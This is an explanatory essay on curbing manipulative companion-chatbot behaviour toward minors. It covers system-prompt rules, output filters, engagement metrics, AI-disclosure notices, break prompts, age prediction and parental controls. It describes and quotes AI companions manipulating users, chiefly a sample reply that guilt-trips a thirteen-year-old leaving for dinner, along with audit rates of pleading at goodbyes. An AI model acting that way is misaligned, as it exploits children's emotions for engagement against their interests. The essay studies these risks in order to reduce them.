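Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, bars businesses that build on Claude from instructing it to manipulate their users, for example with false urgency or by exploiting their emotions. Claude should also avoid flattery and encouraging reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. Anthropic suggests that Claude treat it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them. This check works well for hidden influence but poorly for open appeals to guilt, so the separate ban on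 exploiting emotions matters. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be adults, and expects companies that build children's products on Claude to add safeguards.

Google's best-documented measure is a test for manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues say their experiments expand on manipulation results that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro. All the participants were adults, so the results are little evidence of how Gemini treats lonely young teenagers.

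A developer's written rules can also permit harmful behavior. In 2025 Reuters obtained internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version with parental controls was ready. Character.AI had already gone further by ending open-ended chat for under-18s.

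OpenAI has tested whether its models follow the Model Spec, its rules for how they should behave. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) gave six OpenAI models 596 short prompts covering 225 parts of the spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested, 87%.

The improvement since GPT-4o is probably real, but GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, also graded the answers. Guo and Wolfe had people check the scoring criteria, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are simple and the scores don't reflect how often each situation arises. The test has fewer than three prompts for each part of the rules, so it can't show how ChatGPT responds when hundreds of children say goodbye.

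### One goodbye, a system prompt and a filter

Developers can constrain a product most easily through its system prompt, which they can change in minutes without retraining the model. Different instructions made models more or less manipulative in both CogManip and the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

Suppose an AI companion's system prompt includes "Be a warm friend and keep the conversation going." When a thirteen-year-old types "gtg dinner", the model drafts a reply that appeals to her guilt and her curiosity: "Already? I'll be so lonely! And I never told you what I noticed about your drawing..."

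The developer removes the instruction to keep the conversation going and adds this rule: "When the user is leaving, say one short, friendly goodbye. Don't mention your feelings, ask a question or bring up anything new." The model now writes "Enjoy your dinner!"

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which offers design guidance for teenagers' AI companions, recommends that they show no jealousy, abandonment, neediness or distress when a user leaves. This narrower rule would remove the loneliness but not the remark about her drawing, which expresses none of those feelings. The guidance also recommends letting conversations end naturally, which would cover the remark.

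Even a good rule will sometimes fail, perhaps because the conversation is very long or a user has created a possessive character. The developer therefore adds a filter, a second model that reads the girl's message and the draft reply before she sees it. If she is leaving and the draft breaks the rule, the app discards it and shows "Bye! Have a good evening."

With 100,000 goodbyes a day, the combined effect might be:

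- **No rule.** If the model pleads at the average rate in the farewell audit, 37%, users see 37,000 manipulative replies.
- **The rule.** If it prevents nine in ten of these, 3,700 remain.
- **The filter.** If it catches 90% of the remainder, users see 370.

If the filter also wrongly rejects 5% of the 96,300 acceptable replies, about 4,800 users get the stock goodbye unnecessarily. This does them almost no harm, so the filter can be stricter than one that sends alerts to teachers.

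The estimate of 370 is probably too low, because the pleas that get past the rule may be the subtle ones, which the filter is also likely to miss. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study, describes a companion that told a user leaving for school to enjoy his day, then added, "I want to hear how it all went." The message sounds kind and lets him leave, but it also creates an expectation that he will return. Developers have to give the filter a definite instruction about such messages, and they could reasonably disagree about what it should be.

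The example also contains a dangerous mistake. If the girl writes "I'm going now. Tell my friends I'm sorry", she may be thinking about suicide, and a cheerful stock goodbye would be a terrible reply. The filter has to check for signs of danger first and suspend the farewell rule if it finds any.

Filters work best when the developer can define precisely what to block. Anthropic reported in 2025 that filters aimed mainly at information on chemical weapons reduced the success rate of attempts to get round its safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, while refusing only slightly more harmless requests. Excessive warmth is harder to recognise than a recipe for a nerve agent. Smaller companies can use gpt-oss-safeguard, a free OpenAI model that checks messages against a policy the company supplies. OpenAI has published teen safety policies for it as a starting point, but a developer would need its own policy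 for how a chatbot responds when users say goodbye.

### Measuring something other than time

Companies constantly test different versions of a product on users and keep the one that does best. If they measure success by how much time people spend using the product, they can end up keeping a clingy version without anyone intending to manipulate users.

In a field experiment on a chatbot platform, *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) found that a relational persona raised the number of sessions by about 7% and total time by about 11%. Among people whose first session was social, the number of exchanges rose by 17% to 18%. A product team judged by time spent would keep the persona. But some of the additional use may have been productive, since the persona also increased what the researchers call service outputs in later sessions, and a team that simply minimised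 time could make the product worse.

OpenAI's commitment on time-on-site applies to how it optimises the model's answers, so the company can still set other targets. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT had told staff that users weren't connecting with the new, safer version and had set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal doesn't require manipulation, but it gives staff an incentive to do whatever brings people back.

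A better metric can also reward the wrong behaviour. In 2018 Facebook began favouring posts that produced "meaningful social interactions" over passive viewing, and its researchers later found that this rewarded angry posts, because people comment on them. A company that makes companion chatbots could count how often users leave when they say goodbye, or ask them a week later whether their time was well spent. It would also have to check how the chatbot was raising those numbers, since users may also give high ratings because it flatters them.

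### Do reminders that it's an AI reduce attachment?

Regular notices that a chatbot isn't human are popular with legislators and easy to add. The theory is that people will become less attached to something they know is a machine. Michal Luria, one of the researchers behind the taxonomy of dark patterns, told Karpas that nearly all users already know they're talking to a machine, and that knowing this doesn't change how their brains respond.

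A good recent experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), supports part of this. In it, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the notice differed.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
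| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference to persuasion, and any effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot was smaller than about five points out of 100. Of the participants shown the label, 98% remembered it, but it gave them no new information because 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI.

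In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, telling people the chatbot's goal halved its influence. An equivalent notice for a companion app might read, "This app earns more when you keep chatting, and its characters try to make you stay." Such a notice is promising but untested, since the study covered one short political conversation and measured persuasion and warmth, not attachment over months. People who knew the chatbot's goal also wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no notice (3.4 against 3.0), so the disclosure didn't make them leave sooner.

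There seems to be no published trial of whether periodic reminders that a chatbot isn't human reduce users' attachment to it. Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, who study people's relationships with technology, argue in a February 2026 opinion paper that such reminders could do harm. In an interview with Higley (2026), *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm*, Campos-Castillo said that people who know a chatbot can't judge them may confide in it more, and that confiding strengthens attachment. Reminders may also sadden someone who has nobody else. She worries most that an isolated user might think of suicide as a way to "join" a companion that can't exist in this world.

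These risks are plausible but speculative. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), however, reports that researchers at the University of British Columbia think reminders within a chat could help, partly because some users don't know that chatbots aren't real. Young children are probably more likely not to know this. A clear notice at the start is therefore sensible, but there is little reason to expect repeated notices to help a teenager who understood the first.

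A trial would not be difficult to design. Researchers could vary the reminders at random for a month and measure attachment every week. They could end with the test used in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), in which participants were told that the servers were about to shut down and chose whether to say goodbye to their AI.

### What a less affectionate chatbot costs

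Changing the chatbot's whole manner may do more than adding a notice. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 two chatbot conversations about a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas. One chatbot was affectionate and said things like "I've got your back no matter what happens." The other offered similar advice in an impersonal tone and mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings.

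The adolescents rated the impersonal chatbot 2.83 out of 5 for emotional closeness, compared with 3.62 for the affectionate one. They also trusted it less and rated it lower for helpfulness, at 3.88 compared with 4.29. The difference in helpfulness was not significant in the researchers' statistical model. But it was larger than the difference in trust, which was significant, so the researchers' conclusion that the two chatbots seemed similarly helpful is less certain than it sounds.

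The adolescents only read the conversations, so the study can't show whether either style creates dependence. It does show that the impersonal style would be hard to sell. Among the 253 who expressed a preference, 66.8% chose the affectionate chatbot and 13.8% the impersonal one. Those who preferred affection had worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the impersonal style. They are the adolescents an impersonal chatbot is most meant to protect, but they may be the first to stop using it.

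The affectionate chatbot in this study combined sympathy ("That sounds really frustrating") with promises it couldn't sincerely make ("I care, and I'm always here"). Developers of tutors and companions could take a middle course by keeping the sympathy and dropping the promises. The study didn't test this version, which would be the most useful one to test next.

### Break prompts and time limits

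OpenAI builds break reminders into long ChatGPT sessions. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists stronger interventions that researchers have tried or proposed for apps in general. Examples include a window that interrupts after 20 minutes to ask whether to continue, and a screen that gradually fades during prolonged unintended use.

The clearest evidence about how time-limit prompts affect use comes from other products. TikTok set a default 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, but they could keep using the app by entering a code. According to internal documents made public in a 2024 lawsuit, the tool reduced teenagers' average use in a test from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or by 1.4%.

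Prompts work better for people who want them. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) followed 280 users of an app that makes people pause for a breath before opening social media. The users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open social media apps, and by the sixth week they were trying 37% less often than in the first. They had installed the app to cut down, and there was no control group, so the figures probably overstate its effect on a reluctant teenager.

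Users can't dismiss a hard time limit, but children can get round it. In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell. Their data didn't identify minors, so adults' play could have hidden a reduction among children. Even so, a limit on one chatbot would be easier to avoid than a national rule, since a child could open another chatbot.

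How a session ends also matters more than the fact that it ends. In a 2016 study of toddlers and preschoolers, Hiniker and colleagues found that children were more upset about stopping when a parent gave a warning, and less upset when they stopped at a natural point, such as the end of an episode. Parents may have given more warnings when they expected trouble, so the warnings may not have caused the upset.

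Companion chatbots often remove natural stopping points. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, participants said that their companions ended every message with another question. One man told his companion that its words had made him feel better, and it immediately asked him to describe the feeling. Ending some replies without a question might therefore reduce use more than a pop-up would, without interrupting anyone. An AI tutor can stop at the end of an exercise.

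### Working out who is a child

Special rules for minors help only if the product can identify them. Many children give a false age, so OpenAI also relies on the age estimates that help it decide who sees advertisements. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, if the system predicts that a user is under 18, it moves the account to a version with less sexual, violent and romantic role-play. The system also defaults to that version when its prediction is uncertain (OpenAI, 2025).

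The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that ChatGPT's age-classification system classified about 12% of minors as adults, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million under-18 users a week. If that error rate applied to all of them, about 12 million would get the adult version.

Reducing that number means flagging more adults by mistake. Suppose a service has 900 adult users for every 100 minors. If it catches 88 of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, or 45 people, about a third of the accounts in its teenage version belong to adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were annoyed to find themselves there and reluctant to hand over more personal details to get out. The company has a motive to err toward treating users as adults, because accounts in the teenage version carry no advertising.

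An adult can correct the mistake by sending Persona, an outside company, a live selfie or an identity document, depending on the country. OpenAI says that it never receives the images and that Persona deletes them within seven days. The arrangement is sensible but depends on both companies keeping their word and securing their systems. In 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had obtained identity documents of about 70,000 users through an outside contractor. Users had submitted many of these documents to settle disputes about their age.

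Age prediction analyses everyone's behaviour so that most people can avoid identity checks. Users who dislike this can verify their age, where verification is available, and OpenAI then stops predicting it. They are choosing which kind of personal information to give up. This loss of privacy seems justified to keep children away from a companion that simulates romance. For a maths tutor, it would be simpler to make the product safe for children than to work out users' ages.

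### What parents can control

Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's if the teenager agrees. eWeek's *ChatGPT’s New Age Detection System Includes ‘Selfie’ Verification* explains that they can then manage certain features and set quiet hours. They can't read the teenager's conversations. This is a reasonable compromise, because a fifteen-year-old may need to ask about something she can't yet discuss at home, and in some families the parent is the problem.

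Quiet hours could stop an AI companion from keeping a child up at night, if the child uses the account linked to a parent's. The main weakness of such tools is that few parents set them up. In 2024 the head of Snap told the US Senate that about 400,000 teenagers' accounts were linked to a parent's through Snapchat's controls, or 2% of roughly 20 million American teenage users. Families that link accounts are also likely to be the ones who already talk about technology, so a safe default protects far more children than an optional setting.

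### When children go elsewhere

Each of these measures applies to only one company's product, so a teenager who finds ChatGPT too cold, or loses access to Character.AI, can look for a companion app that doesn't check her age and pleads with her every night.

Nobody appears to have measured how many children do this, but adults' behaviour gives some reason for concern. Lang and colleagues (2025) found that after American states required age checks on pornography sites, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a large site that didn't comply rose by 48%. Searches don't always lead to visits, and most of the people searching were probably adults who didn't want to identify themselves.

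The risk is a reason for developers to choose restrictions carefully. A lonely fifteen-year-old girl has more reason to leave for a worse companion if hers interrupts her every hour to say it has no feelings, or shuts her out because of her age, than if it listens, sympathises and says a plain goodbye. Removing the pleas at bedtime shortens her use by some minutes but doesn't remove anything she came for.
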